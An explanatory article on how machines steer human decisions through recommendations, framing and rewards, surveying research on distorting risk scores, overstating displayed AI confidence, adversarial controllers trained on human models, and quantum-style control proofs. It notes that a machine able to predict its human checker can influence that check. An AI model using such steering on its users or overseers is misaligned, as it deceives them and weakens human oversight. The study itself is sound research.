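# How machines can steer human decisions through recommendation signals, and the safety concerns this raises

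## What does it mean for a machine to steer a human decision?

Many computer systems advise people without deciding for them. An online shop recommends products, a risk model estimates for a judge how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and a credit model estimates for a loan officer how likely an applicant is to repay. Steering means choosing what the person making the decision sees, hears or earns in order to influence that decision. The word implies neither harm nor benefit, and covers both a sales pitch and a reminder that helps a forgetful patient.

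The subject draws on control engineering, machine learning, economics and psychology. It matters for AI safety because institutions often rely on a human decision-maker to check a machine, and a machine that can predict how that person will respond may be able to influence their decision.

### The loop

A signal is anything the machine shows or tells the person before a decision, such as a recommendation, a score, an explanation or a warning. Steering over time happens in a loop.

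1. The world is in some state, which the person and the machine each know only in part.
2. The machine sends a signal.
3. The person makes a decision, partly in response to the signal.
4. The machine observes the decision and uses it to pick the next signal.

*Lyapunov based Stochastic Stability of a Quantum Decision System for Human-Machine Interaction* (Snow, Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2022) models this loop in detail, with a smart watch that guides a dementia patient through hand-washing as one example. In the model, the machine has a recommender, which estimates the state of the world and passes the estimate to the person, and a controller, which watches what the person does and adds its own input to bring about a target action. The model places a psychological state between signal and decision. This state is a mathematical object that sets the probability of each action the person might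 take next, and the controller can influence the decision only by shifting these probabilities.

A signal can also have effects that outlast the decision in front of the person. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, capture this with a pair of equations, which in simplified notation read:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t))

a(t) = g(x(t), r(t))

Here r(t) is the recommendation at time t, x(t) is the user's internal state, such as current tastes, and a(t) is what the user does. Behaviour depends on both taste and recommendation (lower equation), and tomorrow's taste depends on today's recommendation (upper equation). A machine that plans ahead might therefore send a signal that achieves little now but makes a later signal work better.

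In a closed loop, the machine observes each decision and adapts. In an open loop, the designer fixes the signals in advance, or the machine produces them without seeing what the person does. A thermostat is a closed loop, while a heating system on a timer is an open one. A shop that sends every customer the same three emails runs an open loop, even if someone wrote the emails carefully to have an effect.

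### Adviser and controller

An adviser differs from a controller in the quantity that its developers optimise. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) describes the difference using three quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the ideal decision in some case, m, the machine's recommendation, n, and the person's final decision, y. The developers of an adviser try to bring n close to m, whereas a controller is meant to bring y close to m and may use any n that does so. The person's decision follows a rule, y = g(n, x′), where x′ stands for the facts of the case that the person takes into account. If people copied every recommendation exactly, y would equal n and the two designs would be the same. They differ because people discount advice, misread probabilities and have views of their own.

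In high-stakes work, AI usually advises a human who makes the decision. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, observe that developers train such systems as though the AI would decide alone. They argue for optimising the human's decision instead. An expert may reject good advice or accept bad advice, and it takes time to work through a recommendation that contradicts one's own judgement. A model with lower overall accuracy can therefore be the better adviser for a particular expert if it does well on the cases that expert tends to get wrong. Their framework also lets the machine withhold advice when the predicted drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, likewise have the algorithm learn when to give advice.

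An invented example shows how much signals can differ when the facts stay the same. A shop's automated assistant can offer a shopper two pairs of headphones. It estimates from past returns that a shopper with these needs would keep the cheaper pair with probability 0.8 and the more expensive pair with probability 0.7. The more expensive pair is quieter on aeroplanes. The assistant also has a human model, which is a mathematical or learned description that predicts how a person will respond to a signal. The model makes the following predictions for this shopper.

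| Signal | Buys cheaper pair | Buys dearer pair | Buys neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the cheaper pair and show both estimates | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Recommend the dearer pair and show both estimates | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Recommend nothing, list the dearer pair first and mention aeroplane noise | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Recommend the cheaper pair, show its estimate and leave out aeroplane noise | 70% | 10% | 20% |

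An adviser doesn't need this table. It recommends the pair with the higher estimate and shows both numbers, as in the top row. A controller whose target action is the purchase of the more expensive pair looks for the largest number in the "dearer" column, so it sends no recommendation, only a list in a certain order and one true remark about noise. A controller whose target action is the purchase most likely to satisfy the shopper also departs from the adviser's signal. It leaves out the remark about noise because the model predicts that the remark would draw the shopper towards the pair more likely to be returned. Both controllers can stick to true statements. Whether a controller works for the shopper or for the shop, it selects the signal by its predicted effect.

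The recommenders that shops and video sites run today fall somewhere between these two designs. In the standard method, as De Pasquale and colleagues describe it, a model predicts how likely a user is to click on, watch or buy each item, and the site shows the items with the highest predictions. The model predicts behaviour, as a controller's human model does, but developers have not traditionally designed recommenders to plan for how their recommendations change the user. Some researchers now want developers to do so, and *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) argues that recommender design is a feedback-control problem as well as a prediction problem.

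Nor does an accuracy target keep a system clear of steering. A site that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, separate two ways in which a model can achieve a low error. Let φ be the model now in use, θ a possible replacement, and D(φ) and D(θ) the behaviour that people show under each. The error that θ will have once it is in use is

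Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket measures how well the new model fits people as they behave now. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this term "learning". The bracket measures how much the error changes because people behave differently under the new model. If it is negative, the model has moved people towards behaviour that it predicts better, which they call "steering". The identity is a tautology, as they acknowledge, but it separates the two effects.

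*Performative Power* (2022) extends the distinction to objectives other than accuracy, such as profit. An extreme case is the loss 1 − y, which *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) uses as an illustration. Here y = 1 is the favourable outcome, and the formula does not include the prediction, so the machine scores well only by getting people to y = 1.

### How a controller chooses its signals

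A controller's policy is its rule for choosing signals. For every situation the machine can distinguish, the policy gives the signal to send, or the probability of sending each of several signals. For example, part of a policy might be "If the shopper has looked at the price twice, show the discount."

Engineers can write a policy by hand, derive it from equations, or use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program finds a policy from experience. The program tries signals, receives a number called a reward that scores what followed, and shifts towards the signals that bring the largest total reward over time. It can therefore learn to choose signals that score poorly now but lead to higher rewards later.

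Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the method to decision support. A person has to judge which of two exercise plans suits a fictional client, and on each question the machine chooses between four kinds of help: none, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that brings up both on request. What the machine knows at that moment is, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the state. It has five parts here: the concept that the question tests, whether the AI's own answer is right, the person's record on that concept so far, the person's score on three opening questions, and how much the person enjoys effortful thinking. The concept takes four values and the other parts two each, which makes 64 possible states, and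 the policy assigns a kind of help to every one of them. The reward is

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p records whether the person answers the current question correctly, d records whether the person later answers a question on the same concept without help, and λ sets the balance. With λ at 0 the program looks for help that produces right answers now, and with λ at 1 for help that teaches. Nothing else in the method has to change. The program learned from stored records of earlier sessions, an approach known as offline reinforcement learning, which spares people the trial and error of a live system.

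Another way to avoid training a controller on people is to train it on a model of them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first fitted a neural network to records of people doing a task in the ordinary way, so that it predicted each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then froze this human model and used reinforcement learning to train a controller against it, giving the controller a point whenever the simulated person behaved as intended. After this training, they used the controller with real people. In the closed-loop version, the human model keeps running during the session, updating its summary of the person's history after each real choice and passing it to the controller. In the open-loop version, the controller gets no such summary. Dezfouli and colleagues call their controller an adversary, though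 they note that the same framework can serve cooperative ends.

### Three channels

The most direct way for a machine to steer a decision is to make a recommendation. It names an option or gives a number, and it can move that number away from its own best estimate to account for how the person will react. Xu and Dean's algorithm can affect the outcome only through its recommendations.

A machine can also steer a decision without changing its recommendation, through framing or selection. It can choose which facts the person sees, in what order and with what emphasis, and whether any advice appears, as the headphone list did. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) describe a system that never changes which of two answers the AI recommends, only how confident the AI appears. They built a two-stage human model that predicts whether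 a person will revise an initial answer after seeing the advice, and then by how much. They used it to tune two numbers in the formula that turns the AI's internal score into a displayed confidence. One controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises with the score, and the other sets a floor. At a floor setting of 1, for instance, the displayed confidence never drops below about 73 per cent, however unsure the AI is. The aim was to make the person's final answer more accurate, and Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the altered display can mislead.

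The remaining channel is rewards. The machine changes what a person gets for a choice, through discounts, points, praise or small payments. In one of the tasks that Dezfouli and colleagues used, a person repeatedly picks the left or the right square and sees a happy face if the pick is rewarded or a sad face if it isn't. Before each pick, the controller decides for each square whether choosing it would bring a reward. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, so it can steer the person only by timing the rewards, not by assigning more of them to the target square. The person's rewards are separate from the reward used to train the controller.

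One message often uses several channels. "Our pick for you, 10 per cent off today" combines a recommendation, framing and a discount. The person still has the formal power to choose. The judge can ignore the score, the shopper can close the page and the player can press the other square. How much that power matters in practice depends on how strongly people respond to each signal, which has to be measured.

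### Two reasons to build one

One reason to steer a decision is to correct human error. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, so a loan officer who sees an accurate estimate of a small default risk may reject applicants the bank would benefit from accepting. Xu and Dean suggest that an algorithm that has learned that people do this could report a lower risk than it estimates, so that the officer makes the decision the accurate estimate warrants.

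The other reason to steer a person's decision is to serve an aim that the person does not share. Xu and Dean give the example of a hiring manager who disregards the firm's affirmative-action rules. An algorithm that has learned the manager's habits could steer the manager's decisions toward those the firm wants, while the manager still makes them. In consumer settings, the person being steered is the customer and the aim is the platform's. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the platform as profiting from engagement. Aims can also be mixed. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) studies a recommender whose objective rewards engagement but penalises polarisation and any large drift from the opinions users would have held without the recommender.

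The two reasons are harder to tell apart than they look. Xu and Dean give the example of a loan manager who is too lenient with applicants of his own racial group. The bank may call his leniency an error, while he may regard it as a considered judgement. The ideal decision m is an input to the mathematics, so the controller works the same way whether m is what the person would choose on reflection or what somebody else would prefer.

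## How far can one recommendation move a decision?

The simplest case to analyse is a single decision in which the machine's only signal is one number. In Xu and Dean's model, an algorithm sends a recommendation, n, to a person they call a "judge", who may work in a court or a bank. Higher numbers favour the defendant or applicant. The algorithm calculates the ideal decision, m = f(x), from the full set of facts, x, such as an applicant's income, credit history and age. The judge uses only some of these facts, x′, and so has a reason to consult the algorithm. After receiving n, the judge makes the decision y = g(n, x′). The algorithm acts as a controller, choosing n to try to bring y to m. Xu and Dean first assume that the algorithm knows g and that g does not change.

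### Which decisions are within reach

The algorithm has full control in a case if some recommendation n makes the judge's decision g(n, x′) equal to the ideal decision f(x). For a fixed x′, the range of g is the set of decisions that result as n varies from 0 to 1, so the algorithm has full control exactly when f(x) lies in that range. This is little more than the definition restated, but it replaces a vague question about how persuadable a judge is with a definite one about which decisions a recommendation can lead him to make.

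If a judge starts every case with an opinion of 0.5 and averages it with the recommendation n, the decision is y = (0.5 + n)/2. A recommendation of 0 gives 0.25 and a recommendation of 1 gives 0.75. The algorithm can obtain an ideal decision of 0.7 by recommending 0.9, but if the ideal decision is 0.8, the closest it can get is 0.75.

An algorithm can sometimes control decisions even when the decision-maker considers only a narrow range of options. Xu and Dean describe a judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder. If the ideal sentence for every murder defendant is also harsh, the algorithm can still get the judge to impose each one. Control fails when a defendant's ideal sentence is one the judge would never give to someone with that defendant's features, whatever the algorithm recommends.

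### Correcting a curve

Xu and Dean's running example uses a curve that the psychologists Gonzalez and Wu proposed in 1999 to describe how people perceive probabilities. Besides giving small probabilities too much weight, people tend to give large ones too little. In the judge's case the curve is

g(n, x′) = δnᵞ / (δnᵞ + (1 − n)ᵞ)

The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the decision responds to the recommendation. The factor δ raises or lowers the whole curve and depends on x′, so it captures leniency towards some groups. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

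y/(1 − y) = δ × [n/(1 − n)]ᵞ

Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope γ, which is why the model is called "linear in log odds".

In the loan case, δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, so the manager's odds are the square root of the odds the algorithm reports. The algorithm estimates that an applicant will repay with probability 0.8, or odds of 4. If it reports 0.8, the manager acts on odds of 2, or a probability of 0.67, and is more cautious than the bank would like. For him to act on 0.8, the algorithm has to report odds of 16, or a probability of 0.94.

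Xu and Dean apply the same method to a hypothetical judge who is more lenient to women than to men when deciding on release before trial. For two defendants who should both receive a decision of 0.4, the algorithm recommends 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. Curves with γ = 0.5, and δ = 1.1 for women and 0.5 for men, reproduce these numbers. With those curves, recommending 0.4 for both would have led to decisions of about 0.47 for the woman and 0.29 for the man. They leave open whether the judge is prejudiced or relying on what he knows of group averages, and they cite evidence that women were more likely to appear in court.

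As n goes from 0 to 1, the curve rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each ideal decision has exactly one recommendation that produces it. The algorithm has full control mathematically for any γ above zero, but a small γ is a serious obstacle in practice. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 1, moving the manager to 0.8 requires a reported probability of about 0.999999. If the screen shows only scores from 0.01 to 0.99, his decisions stay between 0.39 and 0.61. Xu and Dean leave restrictions on the available recommendations for future work.

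Some evidence suggests that people respond weakly to recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) in which participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7 per cent of cases. The review also finds that people often override algorithmic advice in observational studies. Clinicians responded more strongly in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). When the AI listed treatment options to consider, 38.5 per cent of clinicians chose one of the listed plans, compared with 15.6 per cent of clinicians without AI. When the advice was poor, the share rose from 1.8 to 17.8 per cent, but most clinicians in that condition still chose a plan the AI had not mentioned.

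### Learning the curve from past cases

So far, the algorithm has been given g. Xu and Dean also ask whether it could estimate g from records of earlier cases, each containing the facts, the recommendation and the judge's decision. They assume that the general form of the curve is known and only its parameters need to be estimated.

For the log-odds curve, the algorithm can estimate γ from two cases with the same x′ but different recommendations. Suppose two applicants looked alike to the manager, but the algorithm recommended 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other, and he decided 0.67 and 0.5. In odds, the recommendations were 4 and 1 and the decisions were 2 and 1. Since the applicants looked alike, δ was the same for both, so the recommendations must account for the difference between the decisions. A fourfold change in the recommended odds doubled the manager's odds, so γ is 0.5. Substituting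 γ into either case gives δ = 1. To learn how δ depends on each fact the manager uses, the algorithm needs records with enough different combinations of those facts to separate their effects.

A system can learn how a person responds to recommendations by adding random errors to them and recording the resulting decisions, but this means giving some bad advice. Xu and Dean show that the errors may be unnecessary. The algorithm uses facts that the decision-maker does not, so it can truthfully recommend different numbers for two people who look alike to him. In their example, a lending officer sees only an applicant's gender and receives accurate credit scores for many applicants of the same gender. The variation in those scores reveals how his decisions respond to them. A system could therefore collect the data it needs to start steering the officer while giving him only truthful advice.

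Whether knowledge of people's mistakes helps or harms them depends on who uses it. In the loan example, it helps to correct a mistake. *Steering Fallible Consumers* (2023), an economic analysis of intermediaries that direct customers to particular offers, finds that steering based on good information about consumers' mistakes typically harms those consumers.

### How much depends on the assumptions

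Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm knows the ideal decision exactly, that the judge's responses contain no noise, and that the judge knows nothing the algorithm doesn't. The loan example shows how each assumption matters.

Suppose the algorithm puts the applicant's chance of repaying at 0.8 when it is really 0.6. An honest report of 0.8 leads to a decision of 0.67, because the manager's caution happens to offset part of the error. The corrected report of 0.94 leads to a decision of 0.8, which includes the full error. A controller that removes the effect of the manager's bias therefore also removes any protection the bias gave against the algorithm's mistakes.

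The algorithm's estimate of the manager's γ can also be wrong. If his γ is really 0.8, a report of 0.94 moves him to 0.90, while an honest report of 0.8 would have moved him to 0.75. The distorted report leaves him 0.10 from the target of 0.8, twice as far as the honest one. Such errors are likely, because real decisions vary from day to day and two records are too few to estimate his curve reliably.

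*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser whose client may also consult their own AI. The adviser's best recommendation overshoots the target to overcome the client's prior opinion, much as the loan algorithm does. It also offsets the advice the adviser expects from the client's AI. The adviser cannot fully predict that advice, and no recommendation can remove the resulting loss.

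The curve g can also change. In one of the models in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), a judge becomes more responsive to an algorithm as a larger share of cases comes with a score, so a curve measured during a small trial could be wrong once the tool is in general use. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) considers people who learn from working repeatedly with an algorithm that tells them which information to use. A judge may also discover the distortion and adjust for it, which Xu and Dean analyse as a game.

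Private information is probably the most serious difficulty. If the loan manager has met the applicant and learned that she is about to lose her job, his low decision may reflect good judgement. An algorithm without that fact records the decision as bias and "corrects" it. *Man and machine* reports that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations, so the concern is practical. But people don't reliably know when to trust themselves. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues showing that people rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is less valuable.

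Vodrahalli and colleagues overstated an AI's confidence to improve people's answers, and their results illustrate how much the effect of doing so depends on whether the AI or the person knows more. Participants in the United States saw either the original or the overstated confidence, and the overstated version raised accuracy on most of the four tasks. In a follow-up with British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points in dating paintings and by 1.7 points in recognising cities. The AI's advice on the paintings was right about 90 per cent of the time, while people in the earlier data were right 64 per cent of the time unaided, so almost anything that made participants rely on the advice more would have helped. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that they did not test experts.

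Xu and Dean reply that their results mark a "fundamental limit", showing what is possible in the best case before noise or uncertainty enters. This is reasonable when the results rule out a decision. If a judge would never make that decision even for an algorithm that knew him perfectly, a less well-informed algorithm is unlikely to do better. But a finding of full control shows only that steering could succeed under ideal conditions. The limit also applies only to a machine that sends a number, and Xu and Dean leave open how much more influence an algorithm would have if it could add an explanation.

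They suggest two ways to account for the judge's private information. The algorithm could prompt him for what he knows and include it in the calculation, or it could try to separate his bias from his knowledge and correct only the bias, which they expect to be difficult.

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, asks when an institution should let a biased but informed person decide. Suppose a bank wants to lend when the chance of repayment is above 0.6, but its officer wants to lend only above 0.75, so they disagree between those figures. The algorithm predicts 0.65 for an applicant, and the officer will learn more from an interview. If the interview will move the estimate to either 0.4 or 0.85, the bank should leave the decision to the officer, because it would agree with him in both cases. If the interview will move it only to 0.55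 or 0.7, he will refuse either way, and the bank does better to lend on the prediction alone. In general, Xu proves that handing over the decision is strictly worthwhile only when the person's information can put the estimate on either side of the range where the two disagree.

Xu also finds that the most accurate algorithm is not always the best one to build, because withholding some information about one of the two possible states of the world can lead to better decisions. Requiring a human in the loop can produce worse decisions than using the algorithm alone. If the algorithm is required to be as accurate as possible, decisions can also be worse than those the human would make without it. These results assume that the bank knows the officer's preferences and how informative his interviews are. An institution would have to estimate both, and Xu leaves methods for doing so to future work.

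### Advice that the person may ignore

A judge in Xu and Dean's model always takes the recommendation into account, if only slightly. People often disregard advice altogether. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71 per cent of the time, at a cost of nearly 6 per cent in profitability. Their own model is cooperative, in that the machine tries to improve results by the person's own measure of success. It describes what the person actually does as a mixture:

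actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

Here θ is the adherence level, the share of the time that the person follows the advice. The rest of the time, the person falls back on old habits. The model doesn't depend on why the person deviates. The best advice is the same whether the deviations are random or chosen to do the most damage, as long as the person follows the advice at least a share θ of the time.

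Advice that ignores how often people will follow it can be worse than no advice. One of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples can be read as a doctor choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. The familiar treatment leads to a payoff of 1 in every later period. The new treatment brings an immediate bonus of 0.1 and then the same payoffs, if the doctor takes the right next step. The doctor habitually takes the wrong one, which leads to a payoff of −1 in every later period. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the weighted average payoff is 0.50 for the doctor's usual practice, the familiar treatment, and 0.55 for advice to use the new treatment and then take the right step, if the doctor always follows it. A doctor who follows the advice half the time at each step averages only 0.275, because half of the patients who start the new treatment then get the wrong next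 step. The advice beats the usual practice only if adherence is above 95 per cent. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which advice designed for perfect adherence does worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large margin.

A program can allow for the chance that its advice will be ignored. It evaluates each recommendation as if the person will follow it with probability θ and otherwise act as usual, now and at every later step. If the program has the correct θ and an accurate description of the person's habits, the resulting advice never does worse than those habits. In a simulation of a worn machine whose operator habitually left it unrepaired, advice that didn't allow for being ignored earned up to 13.34 per cent less than the adjusted advice. The two kinds of advice were the same when the operator followed at least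 88 per cent of recommendations. With an operator whose habits were better, the largest loss was about 4 per cent.

Some evidence from real workplaces suggests that adjusting advice in this way can help. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a project in Alibaba's warehouses in which Sun and colleagues (2022) changed the recommended box size for orders where workers were likely to overrule the algorithm. The project used a rule of thumb rather than the full calculation to make these changes. Workers departed from the recommendations 19.3 per cent less often, and packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

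For a single decision with no later consequences, the machine should recommend the best action even if people sometimes ignore it, as long as what they do instead doesn't depend on the recommendation. The answer changes if the advice affects what people do when they reject it. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with simulated drivers and a car that recommends how hard to accelerate. The best action is to accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared. In the least compliant setting, drivers follow any recommendation 45 per cent of the time, but those told to accelerate at 0.5 brake at the hardest available setting 38.5 per cent of the time. Those told to hold a steady speed accelerate at 1 just as often, which does much less harm. The probabilities give an expected loss of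 about 1.02 for recommending the best action and 0.92 for recommending a steady speed, so the car should recommend the steady speed.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm isn't given these probabilities, so it learns which recommendation works best from records of past responses, with noise added to protect privacy. In this example, if drivers are known to comply at least 90 per cent of the time, the algorithm can skip the learning and recommend the best action. The drivers' response probabilities are invented, so the simulation shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is on real roads.

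A recommendation can also affect whether a person follows later ones. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patients who receive a treatment recommendation every day. A demanding recommendation can wear a patient down and make the next one less likely to succeed, while following a recommendation can build the patient's confidence. The program therefore has to account for these effects when it chooses each day's recommendation.

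## Can a machine bring a sequence of decisions to a chosen action?

In Xu and Dean's model, the algorithm fails if no single recommendation leads the judge to the ideal decision. But a machine that advises the same person many times can repeat a signal that seldom works, and use each decision to help choose the next signal. Whether weak influence can add up to reliable control depends on how the person changes between decisions.

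### The control problem

Stochastic control is the branch of mathematics that deals with steering systems that respond partly at random. For a person who makes one decision after another, a control problem has these parts:

1. A state, x(k), which contains everything about the person at step k that affects the next decision.
2. A control input, u(k), which represents the machine's signal.
3. A random response. The person takes an action, a(k), and the probability of each action depends on x(k) and u(k).
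4. A rule for change, x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k), a(k)). The signal can change the person, and so can the person's own action.
5. An observation. The machine sees a(k) but not x(k), so it estimates the state from the actions so far.
6. An objective, which defines success.

A shop's objective might be to get as many purchases as possible in the next 100 visits. Snow and colleagues instead require that, from any starting state, the person eventually takes the target action at every step, with probability one. This objective sets no time limit, so a controller that needed a million steps would meet it but be useless to the shop.

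Snow and colleagues take their hand-washing example from Hoey and colleagues (2010), who based hand-washing assistance on a classical probability model. In the example, the state of the world covers the tap, the soap dispenser and the towel dispenser, and the smart watch's signals are audio or video commands. Snow and colleagues replace the classical model with one from quantum theory because they want to cover a wider range of behaviour, including irrational decisions.

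### A psychological state written as a matrix

Suppose a person can be in one of two basic conditions, b1 and b2, and the target action is more likely in b1. An ordinary probability model would describe the person with a single number, w, the weight on b1. The quantum model uses a density matrix, a square table of numbers. For two conditions it is

ρ = [ w, c ; c*, 1 − w ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The diagonal entries, w and 1 − w, are ordinary weights that add up to 1. The number c, which may be complex, has no counterpart in an ordinary probability distribution, and c* is its complex conjugate. If c is zero, the matrix contains nothing but the weights.

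The extra number, c, matters when an answer combines the two conditions. If "yes" combines b1 and b2 equally, its probability is 0.5 plus the real part of c. Two people with the same weights of 0.5 might therefore answer "yes" with different probabilities, 1 if c is 0.5 and 0 if c is −0.5.

Snow and colleagues use one basic condition for each pairing of an action with a state of the world, so two states and four actions give eight conditions and an eight-by-eight matrix. *Quantum-Like Spatial Decision Dynamics* (2026), a model of how people find their way through virtual spaces, uses this kind of matrix to represent three kinds of uncertainty: differences between people, unobserved circumstances, and uncertainty within one person.

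Each action a has its own matrix, M, which also depends on the control input. The probability of the action and the state that follows it are

P(a) = Tr(MρM†)

new ρ = MρM† / Tr(MρM†)

Here M† is M with its rows and columns exchanged and each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing by the trace makes the weights add up to 1 again. Choosing an action therefore changes the person's later preferences. In quantum theory, measuring a particle changes it in the same way.

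Between actions, the state follows the Lindblad equation. *Quickest Detection for Human-Sensor Systems using Quantum Decision Theory* (2022), which uses a closely related model, explains the choice of equation. The better-known Schrödinger equation describes a closed system, whereas the Lindblad equation describes an open one that interacts with its surroundings. In outline, it reads

rate of change of ρ = (1 − φ₁) × (oscillating part) + φ₁ × (settling part)

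The parameter φ₁ ranges from 0, where the evolution is purely quantum, to 1, where it consists only of the settling part. In between, a person's preferences can swing back and forth before they settle. The parameter φ₂ sets how sharply the person distinguishes good options from bad ones. If one action is worth 8 and another 4, their subjective weights are 0.67 and 0.33 when φ₂ is 1, but about 0.999 and 0.001 when φ₂ is 10.

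The machine sends a new signal every T steps and holds it constant in between. Snow and colleagues let T be random to allow for differences in how quickly people and machines respond, but T is drawn only once and then stays fixed. Their proof doesn't cover a person whose pace keeps varying from one decision to the next, though they say it extends to intervals that eventually stop changing.

### Why quantum probability?

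Snow and colleagues use quantum mathematics as a compact description of behaviour that simple classical models struggle to reproduce, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. They give three examples.

*Lyapunov based Stochastic Stability of Human-Machine Interaction* (Snow, Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2022), a shorter version of the same work, explains that people often judge a hypothesis differently depending on the order in which they hear the evidence. The matrix produces such order effects. Suppose a voter is certain to say that a terrorist threat is severe. Asking her another question first, such as whether officials can be trusted, can lower the probability that she then calls the threat severe to 0.5, whichever answer she gives.

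Another example is the sure-thing principle. If a person would take an action with probability 0.6 if they knew an event had happened, and 0.5 if they knew it hadn't, then the probability when they don't know should lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Experiments have found people whose choices fall outside such a range. The quantum model allows this for some parameter values.

The last example is a preference that oscillates over time. Snow and colleagues cite experiments by Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac (2021), who concluded that an open-system model was the best single account available at the time of how preferences evolve, oscillate and change after a choice.

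Critics of quantum cognition generally reply that classical probability can produce these patterns too, once a model describes the situation fully. A classical state can include which piece of evidence came first. A person who knows that an event happened is also in a different situation from one who doesn't, so the probabilities need not average out. A classical Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present one, can also oscillate, contrary to Snow and colleagues' claim that it can change only in one direction. Suppose a person cycles through three moods, with a 0.9 probability of moving to the next mood at each step and a 0.1 probability of staying in the same one. The probability of being in the starting mood is 10 per cent after one step, 1 per cent after two, 73 per cent after three and 29 per cent after four. It continues to oscillate around one third, by smaller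 and smaller amounts.

The dispute is therefore mostly about which model explains more with fewer adjustable parts. Snow and colleagues acknowledge in the shorter version that other models of order effects exist, but call them ad hoc. A flexible model can fit old data without being right, so predictions about new data are a better test. *Quantum-Like Spatial Decision Dynamics* proposes a demanding test, in which researchers fit the model to people's navigation and then check whether it predicts their behaviour in a different task.

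### Why repeated signals can succeed

An example with c = 0 can show the main steps of the convergence argument, because they don't need the specifically quantum part of the model. In this example, action a1 has probability 0.8 in condition b1 and 0.3 in condition b2, and the only other action is a2. The machine's goal is to put the person in b1, which starts with a weight of 0.5.

The probability of a1 is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If the person takes a1, the weight on b1 becomes 0.4/0.55 = 0.727. If the person takes a2, it becomes 0.1/0.45 = 0.222. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.55 × 0.727 + 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.5, which is the starting weight. A random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale.

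Actions keep moving the weight, but its average stays at 0.5. Two a1s in a row take it to 0.877, and two a2s take it to 0.075. In the long run it settles at 1 or 0, and because the average is still 0.5, it settles at 1 half the time. Amini, Somaraju and colleagues (2012), in *Feedback stabilization of discrete-time quantum systems subject to non-demolition measurements with imperfections*, prove the general rule that, without control, the probability of settling in a condition equals that condition's initial weight. They developed the method that Snow and colleagues adapt, and they illustrate it with data from an experiment on photons in a cavity.

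To improve on these odds, the controller needs a measure of distance from the target. Engineers call such a measure a Lyapunov function if they can use it to prove that a system reaches its target. For two conditions, Amini and colleagues' function can take the form

V(w) = (1 − w) + εw(1 − w)

up to an added constant and a choice of scale, where ε is a small positive number. V is 0 at the target, where w = 1, and 1 at the wrong condition, where w = 0. The term 1 − w measures how much weight is still in the wrong place, and the other term adds a penalty for being undecided. With ε = 0.2, V changes as follows when the machine sends no signal.

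| | Probability | Weight on b1 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| After a1 | 0.55 | 0.727 | 0.312 |
| After a2 | 0.45 | 0.222 | 0.812 |
| Average after the action | | 0.500 | 0.537 |

The average weight stays the same, but the average of V falls from 0.550 to 0.537. This happens because the graph of V bends downwards like an arch, so spreading the weight out around the same average lowers the average of V. V is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value, even though the machine has done nothing.

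The control rule is to send whichever signal gives V the lowest expected value at the next intervention:

u(k) = the u that minimises E[V(k+T) | present state, u]

The machine can always choose a control input of zero, so the best signal must do at least as well as no signal. Since V does not rise on average without a signal, it remains a supermartingale under control.

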